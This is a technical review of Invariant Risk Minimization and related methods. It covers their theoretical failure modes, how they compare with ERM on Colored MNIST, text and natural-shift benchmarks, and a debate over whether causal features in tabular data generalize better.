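A spurious feature can satisfy IRM's constraint even with unlimited data and correct environment labels. The constraint compares the expected target across environments only for feature values that the environments share. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that a network can avoid this comparison by learning features that never take the same value in two environments. The simplest such feature is the environment's identity. Like the "home ground" feature in the pictures of cows, it is invariant in training but doesn't help with prediction in a new environment.

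To test this, they built a version of Colored MNIST in which 90% of the images in one training environment and 10% in the other have label 1. A model that uses the environment to predict the label is therefore right 90% of the time, while a model that uses the digit is right only 75% of the time. In the original task, the two labels are about equally common in both environments, so identifying the environment does not help. The images have three colours, which reveal both the environment and the label. IRM's test accuracy fell sharply once the colour signal was stronger than the digit signal. Balancing the labels within each environment did not solve the problem.

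Colour identifies the environment imperfectly in this task, so the feature values still overlap a little across environments and the constraint still has some effect. With real photographs, a large network might identify the source almost perfectly from the camera or lighting.

To fix this, Guo and colleagues add a second penalty that pushes the distribution of the features given the label to be the same in all environments. This forces the feature values to overlap, and it improved accuracy considerably on their dataset. But it can also exclude good features, such as the cause X₁ in the three-variable model.

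#### Fully informative invariant features

A different problem arises when the invariant features contain all the information the input has about the target. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call such features fully informative. If an animal's shape determines whether it is a cow, the background adds no information once the shape is known. The expected label given both shape and background is therefore the same in every environment, so a representation that keeps both satisfies the criterion.

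Their simplest example has one invariant and one spurious feature, each equal to 0 or 1. The label equals the invariant feature, and the spurious feature matches the label in more than half of the cases, at a rate that differs between environments. One classifier gives the invariant feature weight 1 and the spurious feature weight 0.9, and outputs label 1 if the weighted sum is at least 0.95. It classifies all four combinations correctly, so it has zero error in every environment. No other classifier could do better in any of them, so the constraint holds. But if the spurious feature equals 2 in a new environment, the sum is at least 1.8 and the classifier always outputs 1. Adding more training environments of the original kind would not reveal this failure.

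Ahuja and colleagues prove several results about linear classification with fully informative features. Suppose that a gap separates the two classes in the training data. Many boundaries then fit the data perfectly, and they disagree about examples that fall in the gap. If new environments may contain such examples, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error. (Linear regression avoids this difficulty, because the data fix the slope and the slope determines the prediction everywhere.)

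Even if the invariant features stay within the range seen in training, IRM has no advantage over ERM. Both succeed if every combination of invariant and spurious values in the new environments also occurred in training, and both fail if the spurious features can take new values. This casts some doubt on Colored MNIST as a test of IRM, since its noisy labels make the digit only partially informative. Ahuja and colleagues think most human-labelled datasets have fully informative features. In a version of Colored MNIST with this property, IRM did no better than ERM.

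They fix this by preferring representations that carry less information, an idea known as the information bottleneck. Among the predictors that satisfy the constraint and have a low enough error, they choose the one whose output has the lowest entropy, a measure of how much information it carries. In the example, keeping both features gives a higher entropy than keeping only the invariant one. In practice, the method adds the variance of the output to the IRMv1 objective as a penalty. In one set of linear tests, ERM misclassified 42% of examples and IRM 45%, while the combined method made no errors. On another set, with three environments, all the methods misclassified about 48% of examples.

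The bottleneck cannot replace invariance. Suppose the label depends, with some noise, on whether two invariant bits differ, and a single spurious bit predicts the label more accurately than they do. The bottleneck alone would select the spurious bit, because it has lower entropy than the pair. Combining the bottleneck with invariance doesn't settle every case either. If the background matched the shape in every training picture, the two features would predict the label perfectly and have the same entropy, so neither invariance nor the bottleneck would favour the shape over the background.

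#### Choosing between invariant predictors

IRM can also select a worse predictor when several are truly invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments in which 0.3·X₁ and 0.3·X₂ are both invariant predictors of the label. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies from −1/6 to 1/3 across environments. If θ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects the second predictor, although its worst-case loss over the whole family is higher.

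This happens because an invariant predictor can still be more accurate in some environments than in others. Requiring the joint distribution of the features and the target to be the same in every environment would fix the problem. But this requirement is too strict in many applications, because no features can satisfy it if label frequencies differ between environments.

### When the relaxation accepts more than the criterion

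IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying the predictions by a constant would reduce the error. Kamath and colleagues show that this is a much weaker test than full IRM, which allows any function of the features as a classifier. They use the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, where the label and both bits are each 1 or −1. The first bit, the digit, is wrong in 10% of cases in every environment. The second bit, the colour, is wrong in 20% in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The losses below are half the mean squared error.

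| Predictor | Training, colour wrong in 20% | Training, colour wrong in 25% | Test, colour wrong in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with linear classifiers | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The linear version does worse than ERM in the test environment, even though the invariant bit is the stronger signal throughout training.

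One can find its solution by hand. Suppose the predictor outputs a when both bits are 1 and b when only the digit bit is 1, with the signs reversed when the digit bit is −1. Let β be the rate at which the colour is wrong. Rescaling the predictions does not help if

a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1).

Both sides are linear in β, so if the equation holds in two environments, it holds in all of them. Equating the terms that contain β gives 0.8(b² − a²) = b − a, so either a = b or a + b = 1.25. If a = b, the prediction ignores colour, and the remaining terms give either a = 0, which is the zero predictor, or a = 0.8, which is the predictor that full IRM chooses. If a + b = 1.25, the remaining terms give a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, or the same values swapped. These last two predictors depend on colour and still pass the linear test in every environment.

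Full IRM rejects them because their outputs do not match the expected label. When both bits are 1, the expected label is 0.946 in the first training environment and 0.929 in the second, so an output of 0.956 is slightly too high. When only the digit bit is 1, the expected labels are 0.385 and 0.5, so an output of 0.294 is too low. A flexible classifier could correct both errors. A linear classifier can only scale all the outputs together, which does not help because the two errors cancel exactly.

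The linear version cannot rule out the predictor with a = 0.956, so it selects that predictor for its low training loss. Adding environments would not change this as long as the colour is wrong in fewer than 28% of cases in each. Increasing the penalty weight in IRMv1 makes the predictor depend more on colour. Repeating the calculation with other error rates shows that the extra solutions exist only if the digit is wrong in less than about 14.6% of cases. The problem therefore does not appear in the original Colored MNIST task, where the digit is wrong in 25% of cases.

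Kamath and colleagues conclude that the field needs practical algorithms with nonlinear classifiers. ZIN's penalty is a step in this direction. It compares the shared classifier's loss with the loss of a separate classifier fitted to each environment, so with flexible enough classifiers it would detect the errors in this example.

The penalty in IRMv1 also becomes weak when a model fits the training data very well. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the total training risk is at most δ, then the penalty in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how quickly the slope of the risk can change. Because the risk cannot be negative, its slope can't be steep where the risk is close to zero. If the training environments are similar, a spurious feature may give a low risk in all of them. The penalty is then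 small, and IRMv1 does not exclude the feature. The problem is worse for large networks, which can often bring their training risk close to zero.

Yoshida and Slavakis propose extrapolating the penalty beyond the training environments. They first redefine it by squaring the derivative for each example and then averaging. They then take the largest weighted sum of the environments' penalties, where the weights add up to one but may be negative. For instance, if the penalties are 0.1 and 0.2, weights of −1 and 2 give 0.3, as if there were a third environment further along in the same direction. The method did better than earlier variants of IRM in their experiments. But it can only exaggerate differences already present in training, so it doesn't help with a feature whose relation to the target is the same in every training environment. With noisy labels, the new penalty is also positive for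 a truly invariant predictor.

*DivIL* (2025) argues that strong penalties can also lead a model to discard weaker invariant features along with the spurious ones, a problem it calls over-invariance.

### A predictor that looks invariant only near the training data

Rosenfeld and colleagues also consider the case where the learner sees a nonlinear function of the features. They construct a predictor that almost perfectly satisfies the penalized IRM objective and still fails in new environments. It works as follows:

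1. In the space of spurious features, draw a ball around each place where the training examples of one environment and label cluster. Make the balls large enough to contain nearly all the training examples.
2. For an input inside one of the balls, use only the invariant features.
3. For any other input, use all the features, with the weights that ERM would give them.

In the cow and camel example, this predictor uses the animal's shape when the background resembles one from training. When the background is unfamiliar, such as a beach, it uses both the shape and the background, as an ordinary model would.

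This predictor rarely differs from the invariant one on training data. Suppose there are 100 spurious features with variance 1, so that a typical example lies about 10 units from the centre of its cluster. If the balls have a radius of about 14, the theorem's bound implies that fewer than four training examples in a million fall outside them. The penalty is proportional to the square of this fraction, which shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious features grows. The learner would therefore need exponentially many examples to tell the two predictors apart.

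In an environment whose clusters are far enough from all the balls, the predictor agrees with ERM on almost every example. If the relation between the spurious features and the label is also strongly reversed there, the predictor's error rate can exceed 97%. The construction resembles Goodman's "grue" because it follows one rule for cases like those already examined and another for the rest.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well on the objective, not that training would find it. There is no particular reason to expect a real network to learn a predictor built from balls around its training data. But the theorem does show that a low value of the objective, even with unlimited data, doesn't guarantee good performance far from the training environments. The obvious fix is to collect environments that cover the whole space of spurious features, but Rosenfeld and colleagues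 note that ERM could then be expected to do just as well.

### When the search takes too long

ICP tests every subset of the variables, which is infeasible when there are many. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a more efficient algorithm could avoid this. The paper considers a linear model with two environments and assumes that the learner knows all the variances and covariances exactly. The task is only to decide whether some non-empty set of variables has the same regression weights, not all zero, in both environments.

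They prove that this problem is NP-hard by translating 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into it. An algorithm that always solved it quickly could therefore solve every problem in the class NP quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The problem remains hard even when the environments differ enough to identify the true set, and in general it remains hard even if the predictions only need to be approximately correct. Ordinary variable selection is easier in this respect, because fast methods give reasonable predictions under mild conditions.

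To address this problem, Gu and colleagues propose fitting one regression to the pooled data with a separate penalty on each variable's weight. The penalty is larger for variables that can make predictions vary more across environments. Computing the exact penalties may still require an exhaustive search, but a limited search is enough if the variables have a simple enough structure. Like anchor regression, the method can also produce a compromise between the most accurate predictor in training and the causal one.

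Zhou and colleagues prove another computational barrier under an unproved assumption. In their starting problem, the target depends on a single hidden combination of a few variables. They assume that exhaustive search can identify this combination from a polynomial number of examples, but that no fast algorithm can find it. They then add one spurious variable, which the target affects with a different strength in each of two environments. Any fast algorithm that recovered the invariant feature in this larger problem would also find the hidden combination, which contradicts the assumption.

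The planted clique problem, the task of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network, motivates the assumption, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the assumption follows from the problem's presumed hardness. Their construction also reveals little about invariance itself, because the difficult part, finding the predictive combination, would be just as hard without the spurious variable. The result of Gu and colleagues is more informative here because the search for invariance is what makes their problem hard.

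Both results concern the worst case, and Zhou and colleagues list conditions under which faster methods work. One is that the invariant and spurious features are uncorrelated within each environment, so a learner can test them one at a time. Another is that the spurious features' correlations with the target visibly change between environments while the invariant features' correlations stay the same. But in simulations designed to contain many nearly invariant alternatives, exhaustive search reached the same accuracy as the best fast method with up to 27 times fewer examples.

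## Controlled experiments with planted spurious features

The theorems describe the best solutions of an objective, but a network trained in practice may not find a good one. To test whether it does, researchers add a spurious feature to a dataset, vary how strongly it correlates with the label across the training environments, and reverse the correlation in the test environment. Test accuracy then shows how much a model relies on that feature.

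### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on their coloured digits. In training, colour predicts the label better than the digit does, but at test time it usually indicates the wrong label. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
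| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

A rule based only on colour would be right in 85% of training cases and 10% of test cases, so the ERM network mostly followed the colour. No rule based on the digit's group and the colour can exceed 85% in training, so the network must also have memorized some of the noisy labels to reach 87.4%. IRM closed about nine tenths of the gap in test accuracy between ERM and the greyscale model. It still did slightly worse at test than in training, which suggests that it still relied on colour to some extent.

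### Choosing settings without the test data

These figures depend on settings such as the learning rate and the penalty weight λ. According to Kamath and colleagues, the 2019 experiment tried random settings for IRM and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments. The ERM settings were arbitrary. This gave IRM a considerable advantage, because results from the test environment show that colour is unreliable, which a user would not know when training a model.

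Data from the training environments cannot replace it. If a researcher sets aside a fifth of the training images and picks the settings that do best on them, the chosen network will rely on colour, because colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of these images and the digit for 75%. Training on one environment and validating on the other has the same problem, since colour still predicts the label correctly at least 80% of the time.

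DomainBed, a collection of seven image tasks for comparing methods, includes the coloured digits. It lets researchers choose settings by validating on held-out data from the training environments, on each training environment in turn, or on data from the test environment (*Cross Contrasting Feature Perturbation for Domain Generalization*, 2023). *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which introduced DomainBed, reports ERM accuracies on the coloured digits of 52.0%, 34.2% and 58.5% respectively. (These are averages over different choices of test environment, so they are not comparable with the 17.1% above.) The rule for choosing settings thus changed accuracy by up to 24 points, even for a method with no invariance penalty. The paper concludes that every proposed method should include such a rule.

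Kamath and colleagues reran the original task 100 times with random settings and squared-error loss. IRMv1 usually had a much lower test loss than ERM, so its advantage did not come entirely from the choice of settings. But the IRMv1 network with the best training objective had a notably higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs zero. They then repeated the comparison on the version of the task in which the digit is the stronger signal and a predictor that uses colour passes IRMv1's linear test. The two methods had about the same test loss on this version, and the networks chosen on training data did no better than the zero predictor.

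The later experiments on coloured digits and much of the work on text described below still choose at least some settings on test data. Results obtained this way show that a good setting exists, but a user without test data may not find it.

### Planted features in text

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to text. They used DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million parameters, to turn each text into 768 numbers. They left DistilBERT unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on these numbers, once with ERM and once with IRMv1. The two classifiers have the same form and inputs, so differences in their accuracy come from the training objective.

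The three tasks were to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, which of four topics a news article covers, and whether a film description is of a thriller or a romance. Each dataset contains between about 87,000 and 128,000 texts. The researchers created a spurious correlation in three ways:

- The label generates the feature. They inserted a word tied to the label, such as "pine" for one film genre and "ash" for the other, before common words like "the" and "of". The word matched the label in 70% of texts in one training environment, 90% in the other and none at test. They also corrupted 20% of the training labels so that the text itself would not be too strong a signal.
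- A hidden variable affects both the label and the feature. It overrode some of the training labels and also determined the inserted word, with an error rate of 1% in one environment and 10% in the other. At test, the word always contradicted the hidden variable.
- Selection creates the correlation. They inserted nothing but chose texts in which an existing feature matched the label 70% or 90% of the time. For example, most of the romances had long descriptions and most of the thrillers short ones. At test, every romance was short and every thriller long.

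The table shows the test accuracy of ERM, followed by that of IRM.

| Source of the correlation | Book reviews | News articles | Film descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden variable | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points when the correlation reversed, but lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points on new data that resembled the training data. Based on these results, for a mixture of ordinary and fully reversed texts, IRM is the better choice for film descriptions with an inserted label word if more than about 4% of the texts are reversed. For news articles with selection, the threshold is about 36%.

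The results for the hidden variable are the least certain. Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty weight by comparing test accuracies under 48 conditions, and write that IRM always beat ERM. But in their table of these comparisons, ERM beats IRM for every dataset and level of label noise when a hidden variable creates the correlation. ERM's accuracy in those cases is 74% to 88%, which is hard to reconcile with the 24% to 62% in the main results.

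### How much the environments must differ

Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the gap in the correlation's strength between the two training environments while keeping its average fixed. For the inserted label word, the average was 85%, so a gap of 20 points meant that the word matched the label in 75% of texts in one environment and 95% in the other. With no gap, IRM had no difference between environments to use and did no better than ERM. IRM often started discarding the word at a small gap, and its test accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened.

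Yoshida and Slavakis found IRMv1 more fragile in a simulation with five causes and five effects of a numerical target. The environments differ in a number e, which sets the scale of the causes and of the noise in the effects. The correct predictor gives each cause a weight of 1 and each effect a weight of 0. They measured the mean squared error in the weights on the causes, which is 1 for a predictor that ignores the causes.

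| Values of e in training | Error of IRMv1 | Error with the extrapolated penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.01 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.74 |

Even five environments did not give a good predictor when they covered a narrow range. Extrapolating the penalty beyond the training environments helped in every case, but it could not make up for environments that were nearly alike. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and some results vary widely between runs.

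The two experiments differ partly because an inserted word is easy to isolate. It is always one of two or four fixed words, repeated throughout the text, and the researchers change only its reliability between environments. IRM's assumptions hold by construction, since the relation between the text and the label stays fixed while the planted relation varies. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the hidden variable's effect on the label constant because, if it had also changed, there might have been no stable relation for IRM to find. They also kept the labels equally common in every environment, because they treat a film's genre as the cause of its description, and in that case a change in label frequencies would alter the best predictor.

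These experiments therefore show that the criterion can work when the spurious relation varies in training and the intended one doesn't, but not how often real datasets meet these conditions. The test reverses the same relation that varied in training, so the experiments provide no evidence about features that stayed constant in training and changed later.

### Noisy labels

ERM selects features by how well they predict, so it should rely more on a planted word as the labels become noisier. The comparisons of penalty weights confirm this. When a label word was inserted, ERM's test accuracy on film descriptions fell from 52% with clean labels to 8% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, while the accuracy of IRM with a penalty weight of 100 rose from 69% to 74%. On book reviews, ERM fell from 41% to 6%, while IRM stayed at about 67%.

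On news articles, by contrast, ERM beat IRM by 81% to 73% when the labels were clean. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, ERM fell to 31% and IRM rose to 81%. An article's text nearly determines its topic, so the inserted word was of little use to ERM until the researchers corrupted the labels. This fits the theorems of Ahuja and colleagues, in which IRM has no advantage over ERM when the invariant features are fully informative. It also means that label noise accounts for much of IRM's advantage in these experiments.

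### Gender and profession

To get closer to real data, Grunenwald and colleagues used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. Their classifier had to distinguish a profession whose biographies are mostly of men from one whose biographies are mostly of women. It did not receive gender as a separate input but could infer it from names and pronouns.

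The association between gender and profession exists in the original data, but the researchers controlled its strength by resampling. In the two training environments, 99% and 80% of people had the usual gender for their profession, while in the test data nobody did. The researchers also corrupted a quarter of the training labels, because the vocabulary of each profession would otherwise have been too strong a signal.

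Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised the average test accuracy from 43% to 79%. It helped most when the professions were similar:

| Professions | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Five similar pairs | 28.3% | 72.3% |
| Five dissimilar pairs | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Attorney and paralegal (the most similar pair) | 8.4% | 47.1% |

When two professions are described in much the same words, gender is a relatively easy way to tell them apart. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM removed much of the reliance on gender but still did worse than guessing. In a single run with six professions, ERM alone reached 71% test accuracy, far above the one in six expected from guessing. A model therefore does not always depend on gender when gender is associated with profession in the training data.

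### Actor names

Actors' names are harder to treat as meaningless labels than an inserted word such as "pine", which has little to do with film genres, because a language model may already associate the names with good or bad films. Grunenwald and colleagues tested actors' names as spurious features in a task that involved predicting whether film reviews were positive. In 5% of the reviews, they replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman or Adam Sandler. They used Freeman for positive reviews and Sandler for negative ones, always in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other.

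At test, they evaluated each review unchanged, with the name that matched its label, and with the other name.

| Test condition | ERM | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged review | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Matching name | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Misleading name | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| All three combined | 73.9% | 70.4% |

IRM was much less sensitive to the names but also less accurate on unchanged reviews, so its combined accuracy was lower. With a penalty weight of 10, combined accuracy was 74.5%, slightly higher than ERM's, but most of the sensitivity to the names remained.

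The averages also hide a problem with the strong penalty. Putting Freeman's name in negative reviews reduced accuracy by 14.8 points, but putting Sandler's name in positive reviews raised it by 5.1 points. Accuracy on the positive reviews should have fallen if the model still used the original association, or stayed the same if it ignored the name, so for these reviews the penalty had reversed the name's effect rather than removing it. Because the two effects partly cancel, the average drop of 4.9 points makes the model look more invariant than it is.

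A weight of 75 almost eliminated the effect of Sandler's name in positive reviews, but Freeman's name in negative reviews still caused a drop of 12.4 points. No weight in the experiment worked for both names. The best compromise also depended on how common the names were. A weight of 50 gave slightly lower combined accuracy than ERM when the researchers inserted the names in 5% of reviews, but higher accuracy when they inserted them in 25%. Someone who did not already suspect the names would have no obvious way to choose the weight or notice this reversal.

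### Networks that fit the training data too well

Training only a linear classifier limits how much a model can memorize. A large network can fit nearly every training label, including the wrong ones, and the IRMv1 penalty then almost disappears. If a network gives the label of every training example a score of m, and the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), the penalty is the square of m/(1 + eᵐ). This is about 0.07 at m = 1 and 0.0000002 at m = 10. Even multiplied by a λ of one million, the penalty adds only 0.2 to the objective at m = 10 and about 0.00002 at m = 15. The network could use colour for most images and memorize the exceptions. It would then have almost no penalty in training but still rely on colour for new images.

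Yoshida and Slavakis looked for this effect by training ResNet-18, an image network with 11.7 million parameters, on the coloured digits. Over the last 50 passes through the data, the IRMv1 penalty came close to zero, and test accuracy remained below that of their extrapolated versions. But the harm was modest, as IRMv1 reached 64.7% with ResNet-18 and 65.7% with a network about one fortieth the size. ERM reached 30.9% with ResNet-18. Yoshida and Slavakis chose settings using test data, so these runs may understate how badly IRMv1 can fail in a large network.

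They tried several fixes on the same network. One version of their own method, which also penalizes differences between the environments' penalties, raised IRMv1's accuracy to 68.1%. Bayesian IRM addresses uncertainty from limited data. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) explains that it replaces a single estimate of the best classifier in each environment with a probability distribution over classifiers. If the features are invariant, these distributions should agree across environments. Bayesian IRM reached 66.5%, and 69.0% when combined with the new penalty. Most of these improvements are small compared with the gap between ERM and any version of IRM.

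Sparse IRM addresses memorization more directly by removing some of the network's connections, which reduces its capacity to fit individual examples. Another option is to train only a small classifier on good, frozen features, as Grunenwald and colleagues did with DistilBERT. Their results show that IRM can work in that setting, but they did not compare it with training the whole language model. A small classifier also cannot recover information that the frozen features have lost.

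Yoshida and Slavakis also measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model has become invariant. If a model is perfectly calibrated in every environment, an output of 80% means an 80% chance of the label in all of them, so its output is an invariant feature. On the coloured digits, the average gap between confidence and accuracy at test was 58 points for ERM, 10.4 for IRMv1 and 10.1 for Bayesian IRM. ERM was thus wrong with high confidence, while the two versions of IRM were much closer to invariance but had not reached it.

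### Learning which invariance to impose

All these methods require the user to decide in advance which relation should stay constant. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, propose learning this from the data. Their method, SaCRL, chooses among three conditions: a constant distribution of the features, of the features given the target, or of the target given the features. For each condition k, it computes a violation V_k, which is zero if the condition holds. The training objective combines the prediction error in the worst environments with the penalty

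−(1/β)·log Σ_k exp(−βV_k).

This is a smooth version of the smallest violation. Each condition receives a weight proportional to exp(−βV_k). If the violations are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, the weights are 37%, 34% and 28% at β = 1, and 98%, 2% and almost zero at β = 50. β starts small and increases gradually during training, so that the method doesn't commit to a condition before it has learned useful features. In one test, committing from the start reduced the rate of correct choices from 89% to 79.5%.

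SaCRL relies on the idea that a representation can satisfy the right invariance condition and still predict well, whereas enforcing a wrong one discards useful information. In simulations with three environments, it chose the right condition at least 95% of the time with 5,000 examples. Behnam and Wang also built five tests from published causal networks with known structure, and SaCRL chose correctly in 75% to 95% of runs. None of the five tests included a case where the right condition was that the distribution of features given the target stays constant across environments.

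The results on the coloured digits are much weaker. SaCRL reached 45.2% at test, compared with 27.2% for ERM and 21.3% for IRM, but guessing would give 50%. Behnam and Wang say IRM scored low because it imposes the wrong condition. This explanation is doubtful, because when the labels are equally common, the digit satisfies all three conditions, and IRM had reached 66.9% in 2019. IRM's penalty may also have been too weak, if it received only the weights Behnam and Wang considered, which ranged from 0.5 to 5. Yoshida and Slavakis used a weight of one million.

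SaCRL did better in a simulation where inputs and target influenced each other, so that none of the three conditions was exactly right. It divided most of the weight evenly between two conditions and reached 73.9% accuracy, against 61.2% for ERM and 61.3% for IRM. When Behnam and Wang made the environments more alike, SaCRL's accuracy fell in steps to 57.2%, while ERM scored 50.2%. SaCRL's choice of condition was unstable with two environments and reliable only with three or more.

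## Tests on data with naturally occurring shifts

Experiments with planted features are designed so that a spurious relation varies in training and reverses at test. When a classifier moves from one hospital or camera to another, the relations that varied in training may hold steady, others may change for the first time, and the new setting may contain features the model has never seen. Invariance methods have done much worse on such data than on coloured digits.

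### DomainBed and WILDS

Much of the evidence comes from two collections of datasets, DomainBed and WILDS. DomainBed includes PACS, where the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, VLCS, which draws on four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita, which has pictures from four wildlife cameras. WILDS, which Koh and colleagues released in 2021, focuses on shifts that occur when people use a model. Its tasks include detecting tumours on tissue slides from five hospitals and recognizing toxic online comments across demographic groups.

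Before DomainBed, researchers had reported gains from many specialized methods, but they had used different networks, datasets and rules for choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared a carefully tuned ERM with the best published result on each of four datasets, using accuracy averaged over the test environments.

| Dataset | Environments | Best published rival | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
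| Rotated MNIST | Six angles of rotation | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| VLCS | Four photograph collections | 75.9% | 77.5% |
| PACS | Four styles | 87.8% | 85.5% |
| Office-Home | Four image sources | 65.5% | 66.5% |
| Average | | 81.6% | 81.9% |

ERM came out slightly ahead even though the comparison favoured its rivals by picking a different one for each dataset. When the paper ran nine methods under the same conditions, none, including IRM, systematically beat ERM. Four years later, *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) still found no clear advantage for invariance methods on real data, even with added label noise, which had helped those methods in synthetic tests.

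*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) is one exception. It presents a method that enforces the independence conditions of an assumed causal graph. On real datasets, the method was only competitive in average accuracy, but it beat every baseline in the worst environment. Worst-environment accuracy is closer to what invariance is supposed to improve, so a benchmark that reports only averages could miss a real benefit.

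### Causal features in tabular data

It is hard to say what the causal features of a photograph are. In a table with columns for age, education and smoking, a researcher can pick out the probable causes by hand and skip the problem of learning them. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner, and sorted the features as follows:

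- A causal feature almost certainly affects the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects it.
- An arguably causal feature is either causal in this strict sense, or has an effect that may also run the other way, or plausibly has an effect.
- An anti-causal feature is almost certainly an effect of the target and hardly a cause of it.

In one task, the model predicts whether a person has diabetes, and the environments are racial groups. Of the 25 features, Nastl and Hardt classed four as causal: sex, education, former smoking and marital status. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people who learn they have diabetes often change how they eat, and insulin treatment can make them gain weight. They classed six features as anti-causal, including high blood pressure, heart disease and strokes.

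For each set of features, they trained tree ensembles and several kinds of neural network, about 42,000 models in all. Predictors that used all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within statistical error, both in the training environments and in new ones. Predictors that used the arguably causal features were also more accurate than those that used the smaller causal set in every task. Using only causal features did not reduce the loss of accuracy between environments, and in seven tasks the loss was significantly smaller with all the features than with the causal ones.

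Anti-causal features, which are effects of the target, were also useful. Adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks that had them. On their own, however, they were no better in the training environments than always predicting the same label, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment.

Algorithms that look for invariance did not do better than the researchers' own selection of causal features. Eight tasks had enough training environments for IRM and four related methods, and in none of them did any of the five methods improve on an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features. In three of the eight, IRM was indistinguishable from an ordinary model restricted to one of the causal sets. ICP identified at least one cause in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. The PC algorithm, an older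 method that infers causal graphs from independence tests, found causes in four of 14 tasks, but it classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

The causal sets were often very small, which weakens the comparison. For predicting deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt classed five of the 7,491 features as causal. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal predictors did little more than give the most common label. Such a predictor's accuracy changes between environments only because that label becomes more or less common, so a loss of accuracy doesn't show whether causal relations are stable.

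Nastl and Hardt offer a partial explanation for the success of the full set. If each environment contains the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best classifier in one is also the best in the others. This holds if the proportions depend only on the recorded features, but it can fail if they also depend on the label. Suppose that 60% of people with certain features have label 1, and a new environment contains twice as many of those with label 0. The share with label 1 falls to 43%, and the best prediction changes.

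### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the features labelled causal in this study did not behave as causal features should. They examined three tasks in which the full set had beaten the causal set by the widest margins. Many of the features labelled causal were among those whose relation to the target changed most between environments. These included place of birth and race in the income task, and age in a public health insurance task. Many of the other features hardly shifted. Machlanski and colleagues concluded that Nastl and Hardt had mislabelled some features or that unrecorded variables had confounded those features' relation to the target.

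Nastl and Hardt also raise the possibility that a correctly identified cause has different effects in different places. Smaller classes, for example, improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. Social scientists expect such variation, and it fits Woodward's view that a causal relation need hold only over a limited range. Instability alone therefore doesn't show that a feature was wrongly labeled causal.

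Nastl and Hardt had checked for mislabelling by removing features from the causal set one at a time, adding others to the arguably causal set one at a time, and trying 500 random subsets for each task. Almost nothing beat the full set of features. The exception was a task predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly, where accuracy rose when the model was not given the skill the question tested, even though the skill is clearly a cause. For a task with seven features, 500 draws can cover most of the 128 possible subsets, but 25 features have over 33 million, so these checks could easily miss a good subset if several labels were wrong at once.

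Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation to show when dropping features helps. The target is

y = ax + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a vector of features they call non-causal, and the noise has variance 1. In training s = 1, and at test s is either 1 or −1. The full model won when s stayed at 1, and the model with x alone won when s became −1.

The threshold between the two cases is s = ½ if x and r are independent with mean zero and there is plenty of training data. The squared error at test is then 1 + (1 − s)²V for the full model and 1 + s²V for the model that uses only x, where V is the variance of b·r. Dropping r therefore reduces the error only if the relation loses more than half its strength. A milder shift makes r less useful but still worth keeping.

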